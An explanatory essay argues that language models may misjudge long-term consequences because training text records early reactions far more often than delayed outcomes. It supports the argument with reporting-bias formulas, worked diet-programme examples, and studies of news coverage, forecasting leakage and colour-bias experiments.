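# How the abundance of short-horizon text skews what language models learn about consequences

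## How uneven reporting of outcomes could mislead a language model

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers adjust it until it predicts well how the documents in an enormous collection continue. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, and people often ask them about consequences, such as what happens if a city closes a street to cars, a patient stops a drug, or a firm cuts its prices. To answer, the model draws largely on what people have written about similar actions.

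Most writing about an event appears within days or weeks of it. A new diet programme, for example, gets a press release, a magazine feature and many enthusiastic posts, but hardly anybody records what the participants weigh five years later. The hypothesis is that a language model trained on many first reactions and few eventual results may misjudge what actions lead to, most of all when the effects take years.

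The outcome delay is the time between an action and the outcome that a text or question is about. Short-horizon text is what people write soon after an event, when they can record only reactions and early effects. Retrospective text, such as histories, follow-up studies and biographies, is written long afterwards and describes what the event led to.

Concern about reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it, is older than today's language models. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example: the word pair "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, gives a historical example. Cicero wrote a tenth of all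 surviving Latin, and his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", which makes the Romans look keener on their republic than most of them may have been. In both examples, the bias is in which things people mention at all. When results are delayed, people do write about the action, often at length, but stop before the result is known.

### What pretraining rewards

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model receives a stretch of a document and has to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives the usual score for a text t under a model M:

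L(M, t) = −Σ log M(next token | all tokens before it)

The training loss is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, with the sign flipped. With logarithms to base 2, a token that the model gave a probability of one half adds one bit to the loss, and a token that it gave one eighth adds three. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss.

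The average of this score splits into two parts, a standard decomposition that *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) also uses:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

Here p is the distribution of the text and q is the model's. H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p ‖ q) is the number of extra bits that come from using q when the text follows p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So the best-scoring model gives each continuation a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. If 78% of the passages about a diet go on to report success, the ideal model puts success at 78%, regardless of how many dieters actually succeeded.

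Real models only approach this ideal, and they may err by exaggerating differences in frequency. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) showed mathematically that, in recommender systems with the same architecture as language models, small differences in frequency can grow into disproportionate differences in what the system recommends. Experiments are needed to determine whether chatbots' causal beliefs follow text frequencies that closely.

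Pretraining also has no step for checking how a text came to exist. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue that models pick up correlations very well but neglect where the data came from. They worry especially about repetition. In their example, early safety advice in a pandemic, copied across thousands of pages, can outweigh later and better advice that few people reported. Their argument is based on psychology, not on an experiment, and it describes models of 2024.

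After pretraining, developers use worked examples, ratings or rewards to shape how the model answers. This post-training could in principle undo a skew from pretraining.

### Other things people call a horizon

Outcome delay is a length of real-world time. Researchers also use "horizon" for several other quantities, but the hypothesis does not depend on them.

Some people use "horizon" to mean the number of tokens ahead that a model predicts. For instance, in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter models with added objectives that look several tokens ahead, and compared prediction errors up to eight steps out. But distance in text is nearly unrelated to distance in time. Eight tokens can hold "the dam failed forty years later", while a report of a ninety-minute football match can run to thousands. A model that predicts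 one token at a time can also still work ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay from an online forum, argues that predicting the next chess move well often requires working out the replies several moves on, so training rewards looking ahead even though the score depends only on the next token.

Others use "horizon" to mean the length of task that an AI agent, a model that carries out a job in many steps, can finish. The best-known measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation nonprofit METR keeps up to date. METR times human experts on software tasks and fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. METR stresses that this figure measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. It also doesn't measure how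 far off the consequences are. An agent might need ten minutes to change the pension rules in a payroll system, and the effects might take thirty years to arrive.

A horizon can also mean how much a model values later rewards. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) define the value of an option as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. From choices between smaller-sooner and larger-later sums, they estimated discount rates below 0.005 for the models they tested, against about 0.013 for people. Under the usual formula, in which value equals reward divided by (1 + rate × days), $100 in a hundred days is worth about $43 today at the human rate and at least $67 at the models' rates. The models were therefore more patient than people, but the hypothesis is about errors in predicting later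 outcomes, which a patient model can still make.

### The argument in symbols

Let P(o | A, d) be the true chance that outcome o holds at delay d after action A. Let r(o, d) be the chance that someone writes this outcome up in a text that links it to A. Among all the texts that report how A had turned out by delay d, the share reporting o is then

share(o | A, d) = P(o | A, d) r(o, d) ÷ [Σ P(o′ | A, d) r(o′, d)]

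where the sum runs over every possible outcome o′. An ideal pretrained model would reproduce this share. It equals the true chance only under certain conditions on r, and an example makes them easier to see.

This example uses invented figures for 1,000 diet programmes. At three months, 80% of the programmes are succeeding, and writers cover half of them. At five years, only 20% are still succeeding. The table shows two scenarios for writers' coverage at five years.

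| Delay | True success rate | Chance of a write-up | Texts | Texts reporting success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 80% | 50% | 500 | 400 (80%) |
| Five years, even coverage | 20% | 2% | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Five years, successes favoured | 20% | 10% for successes, 1% for failures | 28 | 20 (71%) |

Coverage is even when writers lose interest in successes and failures at the same rate as the years pass, so that r depends only on d. It then comes out of the sum and cancels, and because the remaining probabilities add up to one, the share equals the true chance. A question that names the five-year delay gets the right answer, 20%, but that answer rests on little evidence. With 20 texts the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20), about 9 percentage points, against less than 2 points for the 500 texts at three months. Because the evidence is not biased, more texts of the same kind would reduce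 the error.

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text is supposed to end, further reduces the evidence about late outcomes. An action taken two years before the cutoff has no five-year outcome to report. Even short delays in reporting affect what a model learns. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, for American economic statistics, and found that for most series its errors roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff, though the samples are small. They suggest this is because news articles report a figure at once, while books and academic papers follow months or years later.

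Now let the write-ups depend on the outcome too. In the table's last row, successes at five years are ten times as likely to reach print as failures. Dividing the formula for success by the formula for failure shows what follows:

odds in the texts = true odds × r(success, d) ÷ r(failure, d)

The true odds of success are 0.2 to 0.8, or one to four. Multiplying them by ten gives the odds shown in the texts, 2.5 to 1, which is a 71% chance of success. Specifying the five-year delay does not correct this, because the texts about five-year outcomes are the skewed ones. More text does not help either, since with a hundred times as many programmes the model would still settle on 71%, with great confidence. Known habits could produce this bias. *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19* (2021), which catalogues biases in pandemic research, lists outcome reporting bias, where researchers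 selectively publish a trial's planned outcomes, and novelty bias, where a treatment appears better while it is new.

Uneven reporting can also make an action look worse than it is. A dam that bursts after forty years leads to inquiries and books, but few people write about one that stands. If the two reporting rates in the diet example were swapped, 2 texts would report success and 80 would report failure, so a model would put the five-year success rate at about 2% when it is actually 20%. The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that models will generally be too optimistic about the long run. Predicting the direction of the error requires knowing who writes about which outcomes.

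Then there is the question that names no delay. "Does this diet work?" leaves the time scale open, and, as Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, remark about requests in general, the model has to infer it. Call the delay that a model assumes its default horizon. If it simply answers from all the texts together, and coverage is even, the formula becomes an average over delays:

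share(o | A) = Σ w(d) P(o | A, d), with w(d) = r(d) ÷ Σ r(d′)

The three-month outcome gets a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.52, or 96%, and the five-year outcome gets 4%. The pooled answer is 404 successes in 520 texts, or 78%. That answer suits someone with a wedding in the summer, but it misleads someone with diabetes, who needs to know the long-term outcome. In principle, that person can avoid the problem by asking about five years.

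It works only to the extent that the model can tell the early texts from the late ones. Some evidence suggests that models register a delay when the text names one. Gupta and Shenk gave seven fairly small models prompts with time scales from one day to five hundred years, and found that the models' internal activity closely tracked the logarithm of the time scale. On a logarithmic scale, the step from three months to five years is as large as the step from one day to twenty days. But they also report a gap between where a model encodes the time scale and what it uses, and they did not test predictions.

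The same Federal Reserve study of economic statistics provides the closest real analogy to a model blending early and late records of outcomes. Statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP growth and then revise it, sometimes for years, but the revisions get almost no headlines. Crane and colleagues explicitly asked the model for the fully revised growth rates from 1980 to 2019. The blend of the two published series that best fit its answers put a weight of about 0.41 on the first estimates and 0.59 on the revised ones. They point out that much text has no clear date stamp, so a model has trouble telling which version a passage refers to. The analogy is imperfect because a revision is a better measurement of the same quarter, not a later consequence. Still, if a model mixed its diet texts in those proportions, it would answer a question about five years with 45%, although the five-year texts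 alone give 20%.

Late outcomes can also be lost because the definition of r requires a writer both to report the outcome and to link it to A, and writers often omit the link when the outcome comes late. For example, a doctor may note a patient's weight in 2026 without mentioning the programme the patient tried in 2021. Text like this teaches a model about weight in general but nothing about the programme. If asked for the programme's effect after five years, the model may then fall back on what is normal for everybody, which amounts to assuming that the programme had no lasting effect. That may be about right for most diets, but it would be badly wrong for an action with slow effects, such as exposure to asbestos before anyone suspected it was harmful. If writers credit the programme when people stay slim but blame the people when they don't, the missing links also bias the evidence, as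 in the table's last row.

The formula counts each text as a separate report, but many are copies. Scholten and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of online news articles are original. If copying happens mostly in the first weeks, as seems likely for news, it raises the weight of short delays without adding information. Three copies of every early report would give the diet example 1,500 texts from three months but still only 20 from five years.

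### Why the skew might not matter

The main objection to the hypothesis, and a strong one, is that counting texts may be the wrong way to think about what a model learns. A follow-up study of ten thousand dieters counts as one document, the same as one happy customer's post. A model that has learned the sentence "most people regain the weight within five years" does not have to depend on the number of anecdotes. It may also have learned that habits lapse, novelty wears off, and unusually good results tend to drift back towards the average, and these general principles apply even to programmes nobody followed up. Retrospective writing about old diets is a fair guide to new ones, and any large collection of text contains a great deal of history.

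Training partly helps the model avoid being misled, because the collection also includes retrospective documents that the model has to predict. It scores better on them if it treats "after five years" as a different situation from "after three months".

A model might go further and correct for reporting bias, since people have written plenty about it. The correction is easy when the reporting rates are known. If writers report 10% of successes and 1% of failures, 20 reported successes stand for 200 programmes and 8 reported failures stand for 800, which gives the true success rate of 20%. But the texts alone do not reveal the reporting rates. The same 20 successes and 8 failures would also appear if 71% of programmes succeeded and writers reported successes and failures evenly. Telling these two cases apart requires a count of all the programmes, including those nobody wrote about. A register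 or a follow-up study that traced every participant provides that count, so a few good retrospective sources could improve a model's estimates far more than their small number suggests.

Past work on reporting bias gives mixed evidence on whether a few examples are enough to teach a model what text rarely mentions. Kamath and colleagues say that text-only models' lack of common sense, the "people breathe" problem, was addressed with large datasets written to supply it. They studied models that match images with text. Captions seldom mention how things are placed, how many there are, what is absent or what happens before and after; Kamath and colleagues estimate that real spatial descriptions make up 0.1% of one widely used dataset. They tested whether a small amount of data might be enough to learn these skills, and found that the open models they tried scored on average 54 points below people.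 Larger models and more data did not produce the skills by default, but captions collected with instructions to include the missing information did help. Spatial words in captions are very different from five-year outcomes, and many of the models in that study are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the result only makes it harder to assume that scale will solve the problem.

Post-training could also help, but delayed outcomes complicate it. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded when it succeeds at a task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Developers must wait five years to reward a correct five-year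 prediction, unless they ask about past events, in which case they have to make sure that the model does not already know what happened.

So the disagreement is about which texts determine a model's answer when nobody has followed up on an action. They could be the few sources that traced the outcomes of similar actions, or the many early reports about this one.

### What the evidence would have to show

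No known experiment has varied the share of long-delay outcomes in pretraining text and measured the effect on a model's predictions. All the evidence is therefore indirect, and each kind has its own weakness.

Studies of written text can estimate r. To support the hypothesis, they must show that coverage falls as the delay grows. To support the more serious version, in which the evidence is biased, they must show that coverage falls by different amounts for different outcomes. This requires a list of events whose outcomes were recorded whether or not anyone wrote an article about them. Studies of text alone cannot show that a model learns the imbalance.

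Controlled experiments can test whether the mix of texts affects a model's answers. An experimenter holds the facts fixed, changes how often or in what order texts state them, and checks whether the model's causal judgements change. If they do, the mix of texts affects answers at least in the laboratory. The experiment would not settle whether the same is true for delayed outcomes, or for models trained on a few good histories.

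Forecasting tests come closer to the question people care about. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), averaged over questions. Lower is better. In the diet example, a forecaster who knows the true rates scores 0.16 on average at both delays. A model that always says 78% scores 0.16 at three months and 0.50 at five years, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get for saying 50% every time. On real questions, everybody's scores may worsen as the forecast horizon (the time between a forecast and the date its answer is known) grows, because more can happen. A model's decline therefore supports the hypothesis only if it is steeper than that of people or simple base rates on the same questions, and if the model's errors lean towards what the early texts reported.

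Tests on past events are prone to leakage, which means that information from after the forecast date reaches the model, so it can seem to predict an outcome that it remembers. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak's shares tripling on a loan to make drug ingredients. If a model is asked whether that is good news for the share price, and its training text includes the later coverage, it can recall the answer without reasoning. Leakage will tend to hide a skew in what the model has learned about consequences, because it supplies the later outcomes that a forecaster at the time would have lacked.

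Models trained only on old text avoid much of this. Researchers can give such a model documents written after its cutoff and measure how poorly it predicts them in bits per byte, which is its loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. If this figure rises for documents written longer after the cutoff, the world or the language has changed, but the model has not necessarily misjudged the consequences of anything. To test that, researchers also need to ask the model about particular actions and what came of them.

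The most direct test available is to have the model predict what an intervention changes. Researchers can take an intervention whose effects were measured after both a short and a long delay, and ask about it with and without specifying the delay. If the error disappears when the question specifies five years, the model's default horizon caused it. If the error remains, and is in the same direction across many interventions with plenty of text about their later effects, biased evidence is the more likely explanation. Large errors in no consistent direction would suggest that the model had too little evidence.

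Changing the training data would directly test whether uneven reporting misleads a model. Two models would learn from the same number of texts about the same actions, but one would get a larger share of retrospective text. Both would then answer questions about actions that appear in neither training set. Testing on new actions matters because the extra histories might improve answers only about the events they describe. In that case, the model would have learned more facts without changing its expectations about anything else.

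## What written text records about outcomes, and how soon

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured reporting bias by comparing known facts about the world with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, gathered by Google around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, although breathing is far more common. Official statistics for the United States in 2006 list 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, where a plane crash is any event that damaged the plane. The web text mentioned motorcycle crashes 269,000 times and plane crashes 604,000 times, which is two or three mentions per motorcycle crash and more than 7,000 per plane crash. These ratios are rough because people also write about fictional crashes and crashes in other years and countries, but those mentions would have to be heavily skewed toward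 planes to explain a gap that large.

In another of their counts, "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. The difference reflects writers' preference for reporting wins rather than any delay, since the result is known as soon as the race ends.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute much of this to writers leaving out what readers can infer. Someone who buys a book doesn't write "I paid for the book and then I owned it", but someone who crashes a car will write that it was a total loss, because the reader couldn't have known how bad the damage was. If writers treat slow consequences the same way, most of the late outcomes that everybody expects will go unwritten, and the surprising ones will be recorded. Text can still convey an expected outcome indirectly. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies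 that dropped glasses usually do break, so a model could learn a common consequence from reports of the exceptions.

They also concede that outcomes are hard to count at scale, because an action and its result often appear in different sentences. Most of the research below has the same problem, and measures a proxy for the outcome delay.

### First findings and later ones in the press

The best evidence that later results go unreported comes from medicine. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) started from 306 articles containing meta-analyses, which combine studies of the same question into a single estimate. The meta-analyses covered 4,723 primary studies, each looking for a link between a disease and something like a gene, a brain measurement or a habit. The diseases included depression, autism, Parkinson's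 and breast cancer.

For each study, the team searched a database of English-language newspapers for coverage in the month after publication, so the team's data include studies that no newspaper covered. They assumed that studies in minor journals got no coverage, because they had found none for 560 studies in the journals ranked just above. They then compared each study with its meta-analysis. A study counted as confirmed if the two agreed on whether there was a statistically significant effect and on its direction, and if the study's effect was no more than twice as large as the meta-analysis's.

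The team divided the topics into lifestyle topics (risks a reader can do something about, such as smoking or eating red meat) and all others.

| Type of study | Studies | Covered by newspapers | Covered studies that were confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on its question, lifestyle | 39 | 5 (12.8%) | 2 of 5 |
| Later, lifestyle | 600 | 58 (9.7%) | 29 of 58 |
| First on its question, other topics | 366 | 48 (13.1%) | 16 of 48 |
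| Later, other topics | 3,718 | 45 (1.2%) | 29 of 45 |

Outside lifestyle topics, a first study was about eleven times as likely as a later one to get newspaper coverage. On lifestyle topics the gap was small, but only five first studies in that group were covered, so the comparison is unreliable. Newspapers covered 156 studies in total, and the meta-analyses confirmed 76 of them (48.7%). First studies had the lowest confirmation rate, with 18 of 53 confirmed.

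The other 35 first studies drew 234 newspaper articles. Of 503 follow-up studies, 398 found either no significant effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Newspapers covered one of those 398, a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The original study, in 1999, had reported that ADHD patients had 70% more of a dopamine-transporting protein in part of the brain, and 22 articles covered it. The follow-up, ten years later, found 19% less of the protein on the left side of the same region. Three newspapers reported the follow-up, and none mentioned the contradiction, although two had covered the original claim.

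Only four articles reported that an earlier claim had failed. All four covered the same 2009 meta-analysis, which contradicted a famous 2003 study linking a gene to depression in people under stress. Fifty articles had covered the 2003 study.

Fading interest alone can't explain this pattern, because journalists still covered later studies that confirmed the depression gene link. Two such studies drew nine articles between them, while eleven that failed to find the link drew none. The first studies allow a cleaner comparison because all of them were equally new. Newspapers covered 53 of the 231 first studies that found an effect (23%) and none of the 174 that didn't. Coverage therefore depended heavily on the result even among equally new studies, so r in the reporting formula varies with the outcome as well as the delay.

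Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found that coverage rises steeply with a journal's prestige, so if prestigious journals prefer positive findings, their editors do some of the selection before journalists see anything. The effect on a model trained on the newspapers is the same whether editors or journalists do the selecting.

The study's one-month window misses articles that looked back years later, including those that kept repeating a discredited claim, as some did with the depression gene after 2009. The study is also limited to the delay between a first claim and better evidence about it, which is different from the time an outcome takes to appear, such as the result of a diet after five years. The two overlap whenever the better evidence comes from following people for longer.

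Newspapers are also only part of a language model's training data. On the same 35 questions, scientific journals contained 398 later studies that contradicted the first claim and 105 that agreed with it. Someone who learned only from the press would believe most of the claims that a reader of only the journals would doubt. A language model could resemble either reader, depending on the mix of sources and how training handles conflicts between them.

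### How far back writers look

Outside medicine, the nearest evidence comes from counts of the dates that texts mention. These counts bear on the hypothesis because a text written soon after an action can't report the action's later outcomes.

Au Yeung and Jatowt (2011), in *Studying How the Past is Remembered*, collected 2.4 million news articles from 1990 to 2010 by searching for the names of 32 countries and territories. They used software to find every mention of a year from 1900 to 1989, including indirect ones like "10 years ago". It found about 630,000 mentions, or roughly one for every four articles. The number of mentions fell nearly exponentially as the years got more distant. The shape of this decline barely changed when they split the articles into five-year batches.

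Despite the overall decline, mentions jump at 1945, at 1939 in articles about Poland, and, in articles about Spain, at 1975, the year Franco died. Articles about Hong Kong have a small bump at 1918, the year of the Spanish flu, which Au Yeung and Jatowt attribute to reporters looking for a precedent during outbreaks of bird flu in 2003. Old events return to the news when they were enormous or when something new resembles them. A zoning rule from 1962 meets neither condition, so it is unlikely to be mentioned even if it had large effects on the city.

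On social media the horizon is far shorter. Jatowt, Antoine and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Temporal Horizons*, analysed about 30 million American and 4 million Japanese tweets from 2013 and early 2014 that contained an expression of time. The times mentioned cluster within a day before or after the tweet and drop off sharply beyond that. Of the American tweets, 58% referred to the future, 26% to the past and the rest to the present. Tweets about the distant past weren't necessarily about results. Among Japanese tweets referring to things more than two years old, the typical words included "nostalgic", "recall" and "young", which sounds more like reminiscence. Jatowt and colleagues say that earlier studies of web pages and news articles, including Jatowt and Au Yeung's *Extracting Collective Expectations about the Future from Large Text Collections*, found the same steep drop.

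Over 80% of the tweets in both languages contained no time expression, and the study leaves those out. Some of them must describe long-run results without a date, as in "never regretted leaving that job".

Private conversation seems to cover longer periods, up to the span of a life. *Reflection of temporal horizon in linguistic performance*, a study of 2.4 million words of informal Polish speech, found that references to time fall mainly into three brackets: one day, one year and up to fifty years. People write down very little of this talk, although personal forums and memoirs come close to it.

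Dates show how far back a writer looks, but not what the writer does with the past. Two studies of news give some idea of that. For *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 458 English and German articles, about 20,700 sentences in total, and marked every sentence that uses time to persuade. "Inflation has been rising steadily for years, signaling policy failure" counts, but "Inflation rose by 2% in 2024" doesn't. They marked 2,365 sentences, about 11%. The most common devices were claims that something has persisted, appeals to a past event, and contrasts between then and now, all of which look back.

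This is partly good news for a model learning about long-run outcomes, since journalists evidently do connect the present with the distant past. But the inflation sentence also shows a problem with such material, because its writer attributes a slow outcome to a policy in passing, to win an argument. The 11% figure also doesn't carry over to ordinary news, because Mahmoud and colleagues aimed for a sample that was 70% opinion pieces.

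In *Structured Interpretation of Temporal Relations*, Zhang and Xue (2018) compared 115 news articles with 120 Grimm fairy tales, all in Chinese. They linked each event to the date or other event that best fixes when it happened. In the tales, 53% of the links were "before" links, where one thing happens and then the next. A typical news report describes how matters stand. Only 8% of the links in the news articles were "before" links, and 54% were "overlap" links, the most common type, where a situation holds at the same time as something else.

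Time expressions follow the opposite pattern, making up about a fifth of the items that Zhang and Xue marked in the news and about 1% in the tales. If other stories resemble these, narrative contains plenty of consequences, more than news does, but seldom includes how long they took. A model could learn from fiction and anecdote that neglect leads to ruin without learning whether ruin takes a month or thirty years. Fairy tales are an extreme case, though, and history books have both the sequence of events and the dates.

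### How long attention lasts

People write follow-up articles only if someone still cares about the story. Cook, Das Sarma and colleagues (2018), in *Your Two Weeks of Fame and Your Grandmother's*, measured how long people stay in the news, using a Google archive of more than 60 million articles and concentrating on 1895 to 2010. They defined a person's period of fame as the longest stretch without a seven-day gap in mentions of their name. The median was seven days in every period they examined, although they had expected it to shrink as communication sped up. Blog posts gave the same median.

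Seven days is probably longer than the typical name's fame lasted, because the team dropped names with fewer than ten mentions and names whose fame lasted under two days. The team also measured how long mentions of a name stayed above a tenth of their peak weekly level. For people who peaked between 2005 and 2009, only about one in a hundred stayed above that level for more than twelve weeks. Even the three-month result of a diet programme would arrive after press coverage of nearly everyone had fallen below it.

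A few names stay in the news much longer than most, and the most famous names have been staying longer. Among the thousand most-mentioned names of each year, the median continuous period in the news rose from 27 days in the late 1940s to 52 days in the late 1980s. These measures ignore mentions that resume after a gap. John Jacob Astor IV died on the Titanic in 1912, and his continuous period in the news ended that August, but because the ship sank, many later articles mention him in retrospective accounts of the disaster.

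The typical duration of coverage hardly changed in over a century, so the internet doesn't seem to be the reason it is short. Adding old newspapers to a training collection would supply more first reactions to older events, but the long-run results of those events would have to come from other kinds of writing.

### Outcomes that nobody measured

Often there was no late outcome to report, because nobody had measured it. In *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics*, Bouguen, Huang and colleagues (2018) looked at randomized trials in poor countries, in which researchers assign a benefit such as cash or child health care by lottery and compare those who got it with those who didn't. Development economists have run many such trials since about 2000, but relatively few have been evaluated over the long run. Bouguen and colleagues conclude from a systematic survey that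 a meaningful number of them still could be.

If an outcome was measured but the result sits in a filing cabinet or an obscure journal, a developer can in principle find it and add it to the training text. But no choice of existing documents can supply an outcome that nobody went back to measure, and a person with every book in the world would lack it too.

The trials that researchers did follow up may also be unusual. Bouguen and colleagues note that several long-run studies estimate large positive effects. The programmes may work that well, but if researchers find it easier to raise money to revisit trials that looked promising early on, the average programme would do worse than the literature suggests. A reasonable first check would be to compare the early results of trials that got a follow-up with the early results of those that didn't.

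### Text written long afterwards

The case against the premise is that much writing is retrospective by design. Examples include histories, biographies, court judgments, which describe what somebody did and what harm came of it, sometimes decades later, and encyclopedias, which summarise all of these. A cohort study, which follows a fixed group of people for years, is an even better record of outcomes because it aims to report on everyone who enrolled.

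Developers have often given such sources extra weight. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it used Wikipedia more than three times over but less than half of the filtered web crawl. The Pile, an open training collection that the research group EleutherAI released the same year, counted papers from a large medical archive twice and court opinions one and a half times. The leading developers no longer publish their data mixes, so outsiders can't tell how much extra weight these sources get today.

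How much this helps depends on how the model uses the extra copies. In the diet example, with even coverage, tripling the weight of the five-year texts moves the pooled answer only from 78% to 74%, because they still count as only 60 texts against 500 early ones. A model that treats a follow-up study as more reliable than a press release would gain much more, but mostly from the first copy of the study.

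Developers also choose these sources for their quality, but a document's quality and genre are only loose guides to how long its author waited to see the outcome. Editors write encyclopedia entries about an earthquake while aftershocks continue, and medical archives hold many trials that stopped after twelve weeks.

Retrospective writing is also selective. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story from Douglas Lenat about Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge. At one point the system "concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous", because every person from that era in the database was. Biographies are a clear example of this problem. Court records would instead push a model towards expecting harm, because they include surgeons whose patients sued and omit those whose patients went home. Long-delay text can therefore be biased even though it records how things turned out. Cohort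 studies and official registers are more trustworthy than the rest, though they also lose track of people.

### Measuring the delay directly

No known study has measured what share of pretraining tokens reports outcomes at each delay. The date counts set a rough ceiling on that share but don't measure it. For example, a book published today may describe a bank's decision in 1929 and its collapse in 1930. The book appeared nearly a century after these events, but the outcome delay is one year.

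A direct measurement looks feasible. Researchers would draw passages at random from an open training collection, weighting each document by how often training uses it. They would keep the passages that link an action to a result, date both, and sort the passages by the time between them, from days to decades. Estimating a share of around 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point would require about 38,000 such passages. That is too many to annotate by hand on a normal budget, but a language model could do the labelling while people check a sample.

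The checking would matter. GPT-5.2, a model several releases behind the current ones, scored 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect when Mahmoud and colleagues had it spot persuasive uses of time with no training for the task. Smaller models they trained on the annotations reached 0.57. But the human annotators agreed only moderately, and deciding whether a sentence is meant to persuade is probably harder than working out how many years passed. Missing dates are likely to be a more serious obstacle. Many passages contain only "eventually" or "in the end", and a careful study would report those as a separate group instead of guessing.

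Such a count would measure how much long-delay text there is, but not whether that text favours some outcomes over others. To measure that, researchers could use the design of Dumas-Mallet and colleagues without its one-month limit. They would start with a register of interventions whose results were measured at both three months and five years, regardless of how those results turned out. Then they would search the training collection for every document about each intervention and record which result it reports, and at which delay. Comparing the coverage of five-year successes with that of five-year failures would give the ratio of reporting rates that the argument depends on.

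## Experiments on how frequency and order in text shape models' causal beliefs

Uneven coverage in training text misleads a model only if training makes the model copy it. Researchers have tested this with colours, durations and invented causes rather than five-year outcomes, because with these they can check the answers or control what the model reads. Most of the models tested predate 2025, so many of these results are now out of date.

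### The colour of bananas

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana", an example of reporting bias. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models pick up this bias in *The World of an Octopus*. They asked crowd workers how often each of 521 everyday objects appears in each of eleven colours, which gave them a record of colour that did not come from text. They then counted the colour words that came directly before each object's name in books, and had 14 text-only models complete sentences like "Most bananas are".

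In the books, a colour word came before the names of objects with one typical colour, like carrots, 5.6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects that come in any colour, like cars. Always picking the colour that books mention most often gives the right answer for single-colour objects 44% of the time. The best version of each model family scored between 34% and 43%. The models' answers also correlated more strongly with the text than with people's ratings, so these models had learned the imbalance.

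A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran a similar test on models up to hundreds of times larger. The table shows their results for four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, with five solved examples in the prompt. Size is measured in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the sizes given are estimates from outside OpenAI. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

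| Source of the answer | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts alone | 36% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 21% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 29% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 42% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

As the models grew, they at first agreed more with both the text and people. In the largest model, agreement with the text levelled off while agreement with people kept rising. The largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 65%. Across PaLM's three sizes, agreement with the text fell slightly from the start, while agreement with people rose. On single-colour objects, the two largest models scored 82% and 81%, almost double the score from the text counts.

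So a model trained on text can be less biased than the text's word counts. Liu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The counts cover only neighbouring words, but longer passages may well give the usual colour of a banana, and a large model could remember it. Or the models may have learned what "most" means, since writers who mention a green banana rarely say that most bananas are green. Both explanations hold only if the right answer is somewhere in the text. We can safely assume this for the colour of bananas, but not for the effects of a programme that nobody followed up.

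Results also depend on how the model is prompted. Without the five solved examples, PaLM's score on single-colour objects fell from 81% to 53%. Liu and colleagues note that PaLM does poorly without examples on other tasks too, so the drop may have little to do with colour. But it shows that a model's answers without examples can be a poor guide to what it has learned.

No one seems to have published a rerun of this test on current models, though they would probably do well on it. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) provides newer evidence from four small models, including Qwen3-4B, but it tested them on putting internal representations into words, which is a different task from naming typical colours. When the gap in training frequency grew by one standard deviation, the odds of a biased colour rose by a factor of 5.7 to 9.3, but the gap predicted individual errors only slightly better than guessing.

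Colour may also be an unusually easy case. Kamath and colleagues point out that colours combine predictably. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model that has learned "black" and "horse" separately can put them together. But "before a game" looks very different from "before an exam", and the researchers find it unsurprising that models struggle to learn temporal reasoning from the 0.2% of image captions that involve it. Long-run outcomes seem closer to temporal reasoning than to colour, because knowing how five years affect a diet doesn't help much in predicting how they affect a bridge.

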